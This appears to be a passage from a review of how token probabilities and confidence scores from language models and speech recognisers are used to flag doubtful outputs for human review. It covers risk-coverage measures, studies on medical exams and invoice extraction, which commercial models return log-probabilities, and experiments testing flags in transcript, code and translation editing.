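*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes another option, a weighted average that gives more relevant tokens more weight. This keeps filler words from diluting the effect of an uncertain date on the output's overall score.

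### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose a team has 1,000 outputs, 80 of them wrong, and time to review 100. It sorts them by score, reviews the 100 most doubtful and accepts the rest. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the two standard measures of such a policy, which for simple right-or-wrong outputs are:

coverage = accepted outputs / all outputs

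selective risk = wrong accepted outputs / accepted outputs

A risk-coverage curve plots one against the other at every possible threshold. Here are four points on an invented curve:

| Outputs reviewed | Coverage | Errors found | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 80 | 8.0% |
| 100 | 90% | 40 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 200 | 80% | 55 | 25 | 3.1% |
| 400 | 60% | 70 | 10 | 1.7% |

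Reviewers find 40 of the 80 errors in the first 100 outputs they check, and only 15 in the next 100. They would find about eight errors in 100 outputs chosen at random, and all 80 in the first 100 if the ranking were perfect. These scores have an AUC of about 0.83.

Using the same scores, a team could report 95.6% accuracy among accepted outputs if it reviews 100 outputs, or 98.3% if it reviews 400. The paper on financial documents therefore argues that this figure means little without the coverage.

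To compare scores without fixing a budget, researchers often use the area under the curve, where lower is better. Vashurin and colleagues use a similar measure that is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

### Medical exam questions

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, put 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing exam to nine models. Each model had to give the letter of its answer and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The study compared the stated confidence with the probability of the letter's token. It also found the threshold on the token probability that best separated right answers from wrong ones:

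| Model | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, answer token | Wrong answers above the token threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 10% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 12% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 26% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 19% |

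Token probability ranked outputs better than stated confidence for every model. The models usually stated a confidence of 90 or more, in multiples of five, whether or not their answers were right, so stated confidence was little help in ranking them. The token probabilities were also too high, but they varied more.

GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, which leaves about 280 errors. Its best threshold would have sent about 710 answers, or 28% of the total, to a reviewer. About 240 of those, or one in three, were wrong, and the reviewer would have missed the other 36 or so errors. These figures slightly overstate how well the threshold works, because it was chosen using the same questions.

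That threshold rounded to 100%, as did the thresholds for three other models. An interface that rounds probabilities to whole percentages would lose much of the information, and one that flags answers below 50% would miss nearly all the errors. Reviewers who check a fixed number of the lowest-scoring answers don't have to guess the threshold.

For Llama 3.1 70B in the study, the answer token's score had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.77 for a score over the whole reply. This is consistent with what Orgad and colleagues found for exact answer tokens. The answer token's score worked poorly for the smallest models on exam questions from mainland China, with an AUC of 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

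All the models date from 2024 or earlier and answered without reasoning first. Bentegeac and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to free text, where no single token gives the answer.

### Extracted fields and labels

Extracted fields are harder to score than exam letters, because the source itself may be unreadable. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, had GPT-4o extract fields from business invoices and tested several scores on 267 of them, of which 26.6% were wrong:

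| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 |
| Classifier trained on token statistics | 0.880 |
| Classifier trained on text-recognition features | 0.896 |
| Classifier trained on all features | 0.928 |

Kumar argues that most errors come from the document. If the scan is blurred and the text-recognition software garbles a number, the model can copy the garbled number and assign it a high probability. The software's confidence score for that part of the page relates more directly to the cause of the error.

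The table is weaker evidence against token probabilities than this suggests, because the score that did badly was their plain mean, with no training. The fourth score also comes from token probabilities and entropies, but it uses their minimum, spread and high and low ends as well as their mean, taken from two different extraction prompts. It also uses the type of field. With only about 71 wrong fields in the test, the gap between 0.880 and 0.896 could easily be due to chance.

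Some annotation systems already use token probabilities to decide what people should label. In *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025), a model answers with a single digit that stands for a category. If the probability of the most likely digit is below a threshold, the item goes to human annotators. Letting the model reason before answering made its labels worse. *LLMLog* (2025) uses the average word probability to choose which lines of computer logs people should annotate. These annotations give the model better examples to learn from, so a low score means that a line is useful to label as well as doubtful.

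According to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), the dominant way to divide labelling between people and language models is now to send people the items the model is least confident about. The paper cites a 2021 study by Wang and colleagues that reported cost reductions of 50% to 96%.

### Why ranking can work where location fails

Flags on whole outputs are more precise than flags on words partly because a much larger share of outputs contain errors. If 0.5% of words are wrong and the errors fall independently, about 9.5% of 20-word outputs contain at least one. Flags on outputs are therefore more precise at the same recall and rate of false flags, but the reviewer has to check 20 words for each flag.

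Averaging also cancels out much of the noise from wording, because most outputs of a few hundred tokens contain a similar amount of unlikely wording, such as rare synonyms or unusual word order. Likewise, the average confidence of a whole transcript tracked its error rate better than word scores tracked single errors.

But averaging also hides isolated mistakes. In a 200-token summary, a wrong date that reduces one token's log-probability from −0.1 to −2.3 lowers the mean by only 0.011. A mean works best for problems that affect the whole output, such as a noisy recording or an unfamiliar subject.

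Multiple-choice exam letters and category digits avoid this trade-off because the answer is a single token with one right form. The good results for token probabilities come mostly from tasks like these, so they provide little evidence of how well a mean token probability would rank long reports.

### Confident errors and random audits

If reviewers check only the outputs with the lowest scores, they never see the errors with high scores. *LLMLog* gives an example in which a model mistakes one kind of log entry for another and produces the wrong template with high confidence. Such errors can repeat. If a model always swaps the day and month on one supplier's invoices, and gives the swapped dates high probabilities, every one of those invoices will pass without review.

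Setting the threshold to meet an error target doesn't remove the problem. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) tested this on fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from receipts. The scores combined the model's stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers and whether the value appeared on the page, but not token probabilities. For each of 40 random splits, Gurram used half the receipts to choose a threshold that should have kept the error rate among accepted fields to 10%, then measured that rate on the other half.

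The usual rule averaged 10.5% and missed the target in half the splits. A receipt that is hard for the model tends to produce several wrong fields, so a sample of fields carried only about half as much information as the same number of independent fields would. A better score, trained on separate receipts, lowered the average to 9.6% while accepting 32% of the fields. That average met the target, but the score still missed it in 47.5% of splits, so a particular batch may miss it too.

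Checking a random sample of the accepted outputs is the direct way to estimate how many errors get through. In the invented example, 900 accepted outputs contain 40 errors. A random audit of 50 would find about two, and roughly one such audit in ten would find none. If n random checks find no errors, the error rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). Fifty checks without an error therefore rule out rates above about 6%, and it takes about 300 to rule out rates above 1%. Audits of this size catch few of the errors that get through. Because errors cluster within receipts, checking 50 fields from 50 receipts is more informative than checking 50 fields from five.

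An audit can also show that a policy is too cautious. When three people checked a sample of Gurram's accepted fields without seeing the automatic verdicts, they found only 1.3% wrong, compared with a target of 10%. The automatic labels used to set the threshold had counted many correct values as errors.

### Displays and services

Some tools show token probabilities directly. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) presents an open-source display for generated code that colours tokens red, orange, dark yellow or black, from least to most probable. A developer can select a token, see the alternatives and have the model continue from one of them. The tool can also average the scores over a statement or a line. The paper reports no test of whether the tool helps people find errors.

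Microsoft's design advice in *Uncertainty highlighting* also presents marks on low-probability tokens as a way to show people how far they can rely on a system. It adds that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with the system's actual users.

*UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that expands a physician's spoken phrases into a full report. The design includes a safety protocol that flags low-confidence output that a physician must check.

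The scores in transcription and document services mostly come from recognition software. The commercial speech recognisers that Kuhn and colleagues tested give each word a confidence score, which a captioning or transcription product can use to choose which words to highlight. Amazon's Textract, which Kumar used to read the invoices, also scores each word it reads on a page. Gurram mentions that the company Cleanlab sells trust scores for extracted fields, and that these scores work with any model.

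### Which models return token probabilities

Developers often can't get token probabilities from the strongest commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* directs developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they have switched reasoning off. They can switch it off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. In a later post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this was intended.

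Anthropic offers an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that part of the response empty.

| Model or interface | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3.X | No |
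| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No |
| Open-weight models on the user's own computers | Yes |

Even models that nominally support log-probabilities do not always return them. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token but produced a server error when asked for two or more alternatives, which an interface needs to estimate entropy. One developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. Another developer, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got no log-probabilities when the model had to answer in a fixed data format, which many systems use to extract fields and assign labels.

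These limits lead designers to use the model's stated confidence, repeated sampling or a second model that scores the output. They also mean that most of the evidence on token probabilities comes from older or smaller models, or from models with reasoning turned off.

### Use and benefit

The designers of these tools expect the scores to help. The closest thing to a field measurement comes from TikTok. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed system in which a model estimates the probability that a video breaks a rule. The system accepts the model's label when the probability is very high or very low, and sends the videos in between to people. Staff check a random sample of the accepted labels at the same rate as they check human annotators' labels.

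Chen and colleagues report that human labour fell by 27% for sexually suggestive videos, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotions. Each figure is the largest share of videos the model can label while overall quality stays at least as good as with people alone, not a before-and-after count of working hours. They find this share by searching over thresholds. The human standard was also modest, with an F1 score of only 0.73 for sexually suggestive videos. The probability comes from a classifier trained on millions of labelled videos, so the result supports routing by confidence in general more than it supports using token probabilities.

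These savings also depend on how people use the items they receive. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites a 2025 study in which seeing a model's labels made annotators more confident but no faster, and drew them towards the model's answer. None of the deployments described here measured whether token probabilities helped reviewers find more errors or saved them time in everyday work.

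## Experiments with people correcting transcripts

Kuhn and colleagues found that confidence scores flag about half the errors in a transcript, and that about half the flagged words are correct. Whether the flags help depends on how reviewers react. They may check the flagged words more carefully, check the others less carefully, or learn to ignore the flags.

### Early tests

The first tests gave little evidence that highlighting likely errors helped people correct them. Suhm, Myers and Waibel (2001), in *Multimodal Error Correction for Speech User Interfaces*, had 15 people dictate newspaper sentences and correct the errors by pen or voice. They corrected 4.8 words a minute without highlighting and 4.1 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each correction took 12 to 15 seconds, so even a large saving in the time spent finding errors could have been hard to detect.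 The recogniser also got about a quarter of the words wrong, and Vertanen suspects that people who see that many highlighted words ignore the highlighting and check everything.

Endo, Ward and Terada (2002) were more hopeful in *Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?* Their editor highlighted suspect words and had a command that moved the cursor to the next one. According to Vertanen, people corrected simulated errors 13% faster with highlighting, less than the 46% a mathematical model had predicted, and the paper did not report whether the gain was significant. Participants had to correct every error, so the test could not show whether highlighting made them overlook any.

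Two other studies used confidence scores but did not test whether marks helped. In 2004, Feng and Sears used the scores to place stopping points for a cursor that people moved by voice. In simulations, these stopping points required slightly fewer commands than evenly spaced ones, but Vertanen notes that the trial with people did not include evenly spaced ones for comparison. Burke, Amento and Isenhour (2006) compared a menu of alternatives with plain typing for editing voicemail transcripts. Shading in the transcripts indicated confidence, and participants thought it helped them identify mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues cite the study as evidence that highlighting can slightly improve accuracy. But Vertanen says that Burke and colleagues never varied the shading, so their results cannot show what it contributed.

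### Red underlining in dictated text

Vertanen and Kristensson (2008), in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, separated finding errors from fixing them. Sixteen people each dictated 40 paragraphs of about 20 words. The screen then replaced the original paragraph with the transcript, and they clicked on anything they thought was wrong. If they clicked on an error, the software corrected it at once. If they clicked on a correct word, the software left it alone and logged the mistake. Participants therefore spent no time typing and could not notice a second error while fixing the first.

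Half the paragraphs were shown as plain text, and the other half had red underlining, with stronger colour for lower confidence, and Vertanen's underlined gaps for possible missing words. The confidence scores were posterior probabilities from a word confusion network. The word error rate was 8.5%, close to what Vertanen and Kristensson had measured for new users of a commercial dictation program.

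Underlining was almost invisible on words scoring above 0.9, so they also analysed the errors on either side of that score separately:

| | Plain text | With underlining | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors found | 81% | 84% | .388 |
| Errors with visible underlining | 81% | 92% | .001 |
| Errors without visible underlining | 82% | 71% | .085 |
| Time per paragraph | 9.0 s | 9.7 s | .372 |

Underlining had no significant effect on how many errors people found overall or how long they took, but people found significantly more of the underlined errors. A result is significant here if its p-value is below .05, the usual threshold. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if underlining had no effect.

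In the plain-text column, people found 81% of the errors that would have been visibly underlined and 82% of those that would not. Low-scoring errors were therefore not simply easier to see, and the rise from 81% to 92% with underlining can be attributed to the marks. Detection of the other errors fell from 82% to 71%, and people may have trusted the marks and read the unmarked words less carefully. Vertanen and Kristensson call this explanation plausible. It would be a form of overreliance, but the evidence for it is weaker because a drop of that size could more easily have occurred by chance.

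Underlining did not help people notice missing words. Vertanen reports in his thesis, which gives a fuller account of the same experiment, that people found 73% of deletions with or without the marked gaps. They found 85% of substitutions with underlining and 81% without, but the difference was not significant.

The thesis also suggests why the marks saved no time. Even when a paragraph had no errors, people took about a quarter of a second per word to proofread it, or 5 seconds for 20 words. That is more than half of the average time per paragraph. Underlining could reduce this proofreading time only if people skipped the unmarked text, and then they would miss any errors in it.

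Participants made slightly fewer mistaken clicks with underlining than without it, so they were not simply clicking on everything red. Although underlining had not made them faster or significantly more accurate, 69% preferred it when asked to choose. Vertanen warns against reading much into this preference, since people may not want to criticise a system in front of the person who built it.

### How many errors the flags must catch

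The two opposing effects can be put into a simple formula. Let s be the share of errors with a flag, g the increase in the detection rate for flagged errors, and l the decrease for unflagged ones. The overall change in the detection rate is then

net gain = s·g − (1 − s)·l

Flags help if this is above zero, which requires s > l/(g + l). In Vertanen and Kristensson's experiment, g and l were both 11 percentage points, so the flags would have to catch more than half the errors to help.

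Their own flags did slightly better than that. With underlining, people detected 84% of errors overall, 92% of the flagged ones and 71% of the unflagged ones, so about 62% of the errors must have been flagged. The formula then gives 6.8 points gained and 4.2 lost, a net gain of 2.6 points. This agrees with the measured rise of 3 points because the formula uses the same data.

The break-even point of one half is only an illustration, because the loss is so uncertain. Working back from the reported test statistics gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 17 points for the gain and −2 to 24 for the loss. The table below keeps the gain at 11 points and shows the net gain for three possible losses:

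| Share of errors flagged | No loss | Loss of 11 points | Loss of 24 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +4.4 | −2.2 | −10.0 |
| 50% | +5.5 | 0 | −6.5 |
| 62% | +6.8 | +2.6 | −2.3 |
| 80% | +8.8 | +6.6 | +4.0 |

If people read the unmarked words as carefully as before, any flags that draw attention to errors help. If the loss of care is near the top of its range, flags have to mark about 69% of the errors to offset it. For most of the recognisers Kuhn and colleagues tested, flags marked between 50% and 64% of the errors, even without counting deletions, so whether they would help or harm depends on the size of the loss.

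When people are already good at finding errors, flags can also lower detection rates by more than they can raise them. Participants found 81% of the low-scoring errors without help, so flags could raise that rate by at most 19 points, but the rate for the other errors could in principle fall by as much as 82 points.

The formula treats g and l as fixed, although both probably depend on how accurate the flags are. Reviewers may rely on the flags more if most of them are right, which would increase both the gain and the loss. They may start to ignore the flags if they keep finding that flagged words are correct, and both would then fall towards zero. In Vertanen and Kristensson's experiment, about 8% of correct words were visibly underlined, so only about four in ten underlined words were errors. People still responded to the underlining, at least over 20 short paragraphs.

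### Live correction of Whisper transcripts

Kuhn and colleagues tested flags on transcripts from Whisper, a modern recogniser. They had 36 native German speakers correct transcripts of three recordings, each three minutes long, with word error rates of 5.5% to 6.3%. Participants had to edit while the audio played, without replaying it, so that differences in effort between them would not hide the effect of the flags.

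Each person used three interfaces, in varying order. One had no flags. Another used a threshold between 0.70 and 0.88, meant to balance errors caught against false flags, and the third used a threshold of 0.99 to catch more errors. The flags were wavy red underlines like those of a spellchecker, and the instructions warned that they were not always right. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

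| Interface | Words flagged | Reduction in word error rate | Odds of changing flagged words, relative to unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | none | 0.47 | |
| Balanced threshold | about 4% | 0.48 | 2.64 (1.87 to 3.73) |
| High threshold | 13% to 21% | 0.45 | 1.31 (0.84 to 2.03) |

Participants removed just under half of the errors with each interface. The differences in the third column were not significant (p = .767). They also rated the three interfaces about equally for efficiency.

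The last column shows that people were more likely to correct flagged errors than unflagged ones at the balanced threshold. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If people changed 40% of the unflagged errors, for example, odds 2.64 times as high would mean that they changed 64% of the flagged ones. This is weaker evidence than Vertanen and Kristensson's because it compares different words within one interface. Low-scoring errors may be more garbled and easier to notice, in which case people would have corrected more of them even without flags.

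At the high threshold, the association was no longer significant. Only about 6% of the words in a transcript were wrong, but 13% to 21% were flagged, so more than half the flags had to be false. Participants rated these flags as less correct than those at the balanced threshold (2.9 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale) and less useful (3.3 against 4.1). In optional comments on the flags, ten of 16 people called them irritating, and seven said they had begun to ignore them. Flagging more words therefore raises the share of errors flagged, but it can also make each flag less useful.

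At the balanced threshold, Whisper's recall in the English recordings was 0.54. With a gain and loss of 11 points each, the formula predicts an improvement of 0.9 points, close to the observed 1 point.

The agreement is partly luck, though. That recall figure leaves out deletions and depends on thresholds chosen with hindsight. In the German transcripts, about 4% of the words were flagged and about 6% were wrong. If half the flags were right, they covered only about a third of the errors, and the formula would predict a loss of nearly 4 points. The results varied so much between people that the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of roughly 8 points to a gain of roughly 8, a range that includes both predictions and no effect at all.

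Time pressure is another possible explanation. A transcript of average length with 6% errors has about 28 errors, or one every six or seven seconds, and participants corrected about half of them. If typing speed limited participants, they could have noticed more errors than they had time to fix. Each flagged error they corrected would then have left them too little time to correct an unflagged one, and the total corrected would have stayed the same however many errors were flagged.

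Correcting a live transcript is difficult even for groups. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), groups edited one together and reduced its word error rate from 9.3% to an average of 6.2%, leaving two thirds of the errors. Four ways of organising the editing produced similar results. In their comments, 31 participants described the task as stressful or demanding, and 13 called it relaxing or easy.

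Kuhn and colleagues' experiment does not test their suggestion that flags also appear ineffective when people correct a transcript at their own pace. A person with time to fix every error they notice would lose nothing by fixing the flagged ones first, and might then read the rest.

### Slower playback for doubtful results

The most encouraging result comes from *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2025), which tested audible flags. People who are blind or who dictate to a smart speaker may have to check a transcript by listening to a synthetic voice read it. Errors are hard to catch this way because many sound like the words they replace.

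Nowrin and Vertanen recruited 48 people online and had each of them dictate 40 phrases of five to ten words. Google's recogniser transcribed the phrases with a word error rate of 15%, and a synthetic voice read back each result once. Participants then said whether it matched the original phrase, which they could still see. Each person heard ten phrases in each of four ways:

| Playback | Correct judgements | Listening and answering time |
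|---|---|---|
| Normal speed (200 words a minute) | 80% | 4.52 s |
| Always slow (140 words a minute) | 76% | 5.43 s |
| Slow only when confidence was low | 85% | 4.85 s |
| Normal speed, with a beep first when confidence was low | 79% | 5.42 s |

Slowing only the doubtful results gave the best accuracy and took 7% longer than normal playback. It was significantly more accurate than slowing everything (p = .002), but its advantage over playing everything at normal speed was not significant (p = .1). A designer deciding whether to add the feature would care most about the comparison with normal speed, and Nowrin and Vertanen accept that it needs further research.

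This kind of flag might work better than underlining partly because it applied to a whole phrase and so did not have to locate the error. In a pilot study, the chosen threshold also caught 85% of the phrases with errors, though it wrongly flagged 25% of the correct ones. With so few errors left unflagged, overreliance on the flag could do much less harm. For a recall of 85% and a gain and loss of 11 points each, the formula predicts a net gain of almost 8 points. This prediction is only loosely comparable with the experiment's result, which counted correct judgements on all phrases, including those without errors.

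Flags on whole phrases can also be more precise than flags on words. If 40% of the phrases were wrong (a figure assumed for illustration), the pilot rates would give a precision of 69%. A listener who ignored the words and reported an error whenever the voice slowed down would then have been right 79% of the time. This strategy would be right 75% to 85% of the time, depending on the share of wrong phrases. Participants may therefore have reached 85% partly by following the cue instead of hearing the errors.

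But the beep gave them the same information, and they scored only 79% with it. Unlike a beep, slower speech makes the doubtful words easier to hear. When a slowed phrase is already correct, the slowing adds little more than a second of listening, and the listener has nothing to look up or dismiss. This explanation fits the averages, but the difference between slowing and beeping was not significant (p = .2).

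People could notice that a phrase was wrong without knowing where the error was. Across all four kinds of playback, they located 49% of the individual errors and only 2% of the inserted words. The data were too sparse to show whether slowing the playback helped people locate errors. The location is unnecessary if a system asks the speaker to repeat the whole phrase, but someone editing a long transcript needs it.

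Participants' opinions again poorly predicted their performance. Selective slowing gave them the highest accuracy, but only 86% found errors easy to identify with it, compared with 92% to 94% for each of the other kinds of playback.

Asking the speaker to repeat a doubtful passage goes further, because it adds new evidence. The system in *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) does this during live recognition. It quotes the words on either side of the passage and asks what came between them. A language model then uses the repetition to revise only that passage. The system's scorer is trained to predict whether clearer audio would change the transcript. This is meant to avoid questions about errors that repetition would not fix, such as confusing words that sound alike.

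This reduced the word error rate by up to 24% while limiting interruptions and repeated words. The trained scorer also caught many more errors than entropy when most flags had to be correct. On one set of meeting recordings, with thresholds set so that 70% of flagged tokens were errors, the scorer caught 39% of the errors and entropy caught 6%. Parashar and colleagues leave interface design to future work, so their results do not show how speakers would react to the interruptions.

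### Small samples and a single hearing

None of these experiments was large enough to rule out a modest benefit from flags. In Vertanen and Kristensson's experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the overall detection rate runs from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 10. With the same variation between people, a new experiment would need about 160 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain of about 3 points that they observed. A gain of that size might matter to a company that corrects thousands of hours of speech. Detecting the loss on unflagged errors is just as important, because the break-even point depends on it.

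None of the tasks involved replaying the recording, either. Participants in Vertanen and Kristensson's study relied on their memory of what they had just dictated, while those in Kuhn and colleagues' study heard the speech once and those in Nowrin and Vertanen's study heard the synthetic voice once. A transcriber with enough time could replay the audio at every flag, which would probably increase the gain on flagged errors. Replaying the whole recording while reading might also limit the loss on unflagged ones. But a transcriber paid by the hour of audio has a reason to check only the flags.

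Better recognisers could make flags more useful or less. Vertanen suggests that flags might become more useful as word error rates approach zero, because people would come to assume that the text is right and would need a prompt to check it. But with fewer errors, a larger share of the flags would be false unless the scores improved, and participants who saw too many false flags said the flags were irritating. An experiment on this would need long transcripts with few errors, and enough hours of work for people to become bored.

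## Experiments with people editing code and translations

Like transcribers, programmers and translators often correct text that a model wrote, and they have ways to check it. A programmer can run the code, and a translator can read the original. Researchers have tested flags based on the model's probabilities in both kinds of work. They have also tested flags based on other people's corrections, to see how much reviewers might gain from better flags.

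### Thirty programmers and three faulty programs

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers at a large American technology company three short Python exercises. Each exercise came with a program containing errors, written by Codex, OpenAI's code model at the time. Participants had up to ten minutes per exercise and could run a set of tests on their code.

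Each person did one exercise with no flags and one with flags on tokens that Codex had given a probability below 0.694. In the third, an "edit model" flagged the tokens that other programmers had tended to change. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.694 so that the two kinds of flag would cover almost the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters in all. The p-values below test for any difference among the conditions:

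| | No flags | Probability flags | Edit-model flags | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 | .002 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% | .145 |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 | .009 |
| Usefulness of flags (1 to 7) | | 2.9 | 3.9 | <.001 |

People worked significantly faster with edit-model flags than with probability flags (p = .003). They were also faster with edit-model flags than with no flags, but that difference was just short of significant (p = .066). Probability flags made no significant difference to speed compared with no flags (p = .511).

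The time limit makes these results harder to interpret. It stopped 70% of people working without flags or with probability flags, and 44% of those with edit-model flags. Those who finished took an average of about 7.6 minutes without flags, 8.6 with probability flags and 7.5 with edit-model flags. The edit model's advantage over no flags therefore came from more people finishing in time. On two of the exercises, everyone who finished passed all the tests, so the test results also depend heavily on who finished.

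The drop from 38% to 30% of tests passed is equivalent to two or three of the 30 people failing instead of passing. That difference is too small to show that probability flags do harm, and a study of this size could also have missed a modest benefit.

### What the probability flags marked

The positions of the flags give a clearer reason for doubt than the averages do:

| Exercise | Errors in the program | What the probability flags marked |
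|---|---|---|
| Check whether a number's only prime factors are 2, 3 and 5 | Wrong function name, "end" used as a keyword, "true" and "false" without capitals | None of these errors, but "def" and other correct tokens |
| Write a number in base 7 | An extra "0" in every output | Correct words such as "class", "if", "else" and "return" |
| Find the most common word | "List" used without being imported, "fromkeys" misused | "fromkeys", but also a comment and a correct list |

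Many of the flagged tokens were at the start of a statement, in a comparison such as "<=", or in a new variable name. At these points, a programmer can often continue in several acceptable ways. This result is consistent with Gros and Devanbu's finding that token probability was a poor guide to faulty lines.

The first program probably also shows the opposite problem, wrong tokens with high probabilities. Codex had answered a Python exercise in something much closer to Ruby, where "end" closes a block and "true" is lowercase. Once the program had started that way, those tokens would have had high probabilities, even though they were errors in Python.

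The probability flags hardly changed what programmers did. Of the tokens these flags marked, programmers changed 23% when the flags were hidden and 26% when they were visible. For the tokens marked by the edit model, the figure rose from 47% to 65%. One participant reported ignoring the probability flags because there were so many that they were "noise".

### An edit model close to an answer key

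To build the edit model, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked nine other programmers to correct Codex's programs, with six working on each program. A token's edit probability was the share of those six who changed or removed it, and the researchers flagged tokens that at least four had changed or removed.

This makes the edit model close to an answer key. It is based on how people fixed these particular programs, so it cannot score a new one. In the exercise on common words, it flagged only "List" and "fromkeys", and fixing them was the smallest change that made the program work. Vasconcelos and colleagues call this a best case. They suggest that developers could train a general edit model on the records that coding assistants already keep of users' changes.

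A general model would be less accurate, and it would also tend to miss the errors its users miss. If programmers usually overlook a certain bug, they leave it in the code, and the model learns that such code needs no editing. It would also learn from changes people make for taste, such as renaming a variable.

In the base 7 exercise, removing the flagged "0" was enough to pass the tests, but the program still lacked code for a special case that the tests didn't cover. Three of nine people with edit-model flags submitted it in that state, as did three of ten with probability flags and two of 11 with no flags. The flags did not clearly make the mistake more common. But the people who made it submitted after an average of 6.8 minutes with edit-model flags, 9.1 with probability flags and 7.5 with none. Some of them may have stopped looking once they had dealt with the only flag. In interviews,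 several participants said they assumed that code without a flag was correct.

### Flags with alternatives and explanations

In *HiLDe*, Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) tried to fix problems with using entropy to flag choices in code. Entropy alone flagged many choices that hardly mattered, such as variable names and debugging messages, and people in their pilot tests felt overwhelmed. It also missed some wrong choices, such as a popular library function that didn't suit the task.

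Their tool uses a second language model to estimate how much each alternative token would change the program. It adjusts the entropy accordingly and flags only a few tokens where an alternative would substantially change the program. The programmer can select a flag to see the alternatives, each with a short explanation, and switch to one of them.

Eighteen people, most of them students, used this tool for two programming tasks and an ordinary assistant for two others. The ordinary assistant ran on the same model and offered up to five complete versions of the code, but no flags. The model tended to write insecure code for all four tasks. Solutions written with this tool averaged 2.67 security weaknesses, compared with 3.89 for the ordinary assistant, a reduction of 31% (p = .01). People using this tool spent about twice as long considering each suggestion (76 seconds compared with 36) and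 took about 30% longer over each task, though the difference in task time narrowly missed significance (p = .053).

The experiment had no condition with flags alone, so it can't show how much they contributed. The alternatives probably accounted for much of the benefit. In a task that involved storing passwords, every solution written with the ordinary assistant used an insecure method to protect them, because the assistant suggested nothing else. The new tool listed stronger methods and explained how they differed. Without those alternatives, a flag on the weak method would have helped only someone who already knew a better one. Even with the alternatives, nobody using the new tool fully fixed a weakness in how one program handled file paths.

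### Uncertainty flags for professional translators

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested flags under more realistic conditions. Over two weeks, 24 professional translators each corrected machine translations of the same English text, about 6,800 words from social media posts and biomedical abstracts. Half worked in Italian and half in Dutch. NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, produced the translations.

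Sarti and colleagues assigned three translators per language to each of four conditions. The first group saw no flags. The second saw flags based on NLLB's own uncertainty, and the third saw flags from XCOMET, a detector trained on errors that people had marked. The fourth saw consensus flags, which marked text that at least two of three other professionals had changed. Before assigning the conditions, they measured everyone's speed on a short practice task, so that each group would have a fast, an average and a slow translator.

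The uncertainty score relies on dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network. Developers normally use dropout only in training, but Sarti and colleagues left it on and had NLLB score each translation ten times. A token's uncertainty is the variance of its ten log-probabilities (their average squared distance from their mean).

Here are two invented tokens, with three runs instead of ten:

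| Token | Log-probabilities | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of several synonyms | −1.1, −1.2, −1.3 | −1.2 | 0.007 |
| A doubtful medical term | −0.1, −1.0, −2.5 | −1.2 | 0.98 |

A mean log-probability of −1.2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.3, so a probability threshold would treat the two tokens alike. The variance distinguishes them, because the altered networks assign similar probabilities to the synonym but different ones to the medical term. Zhang and colleagues use the same idea when they randomly change a model's weights.

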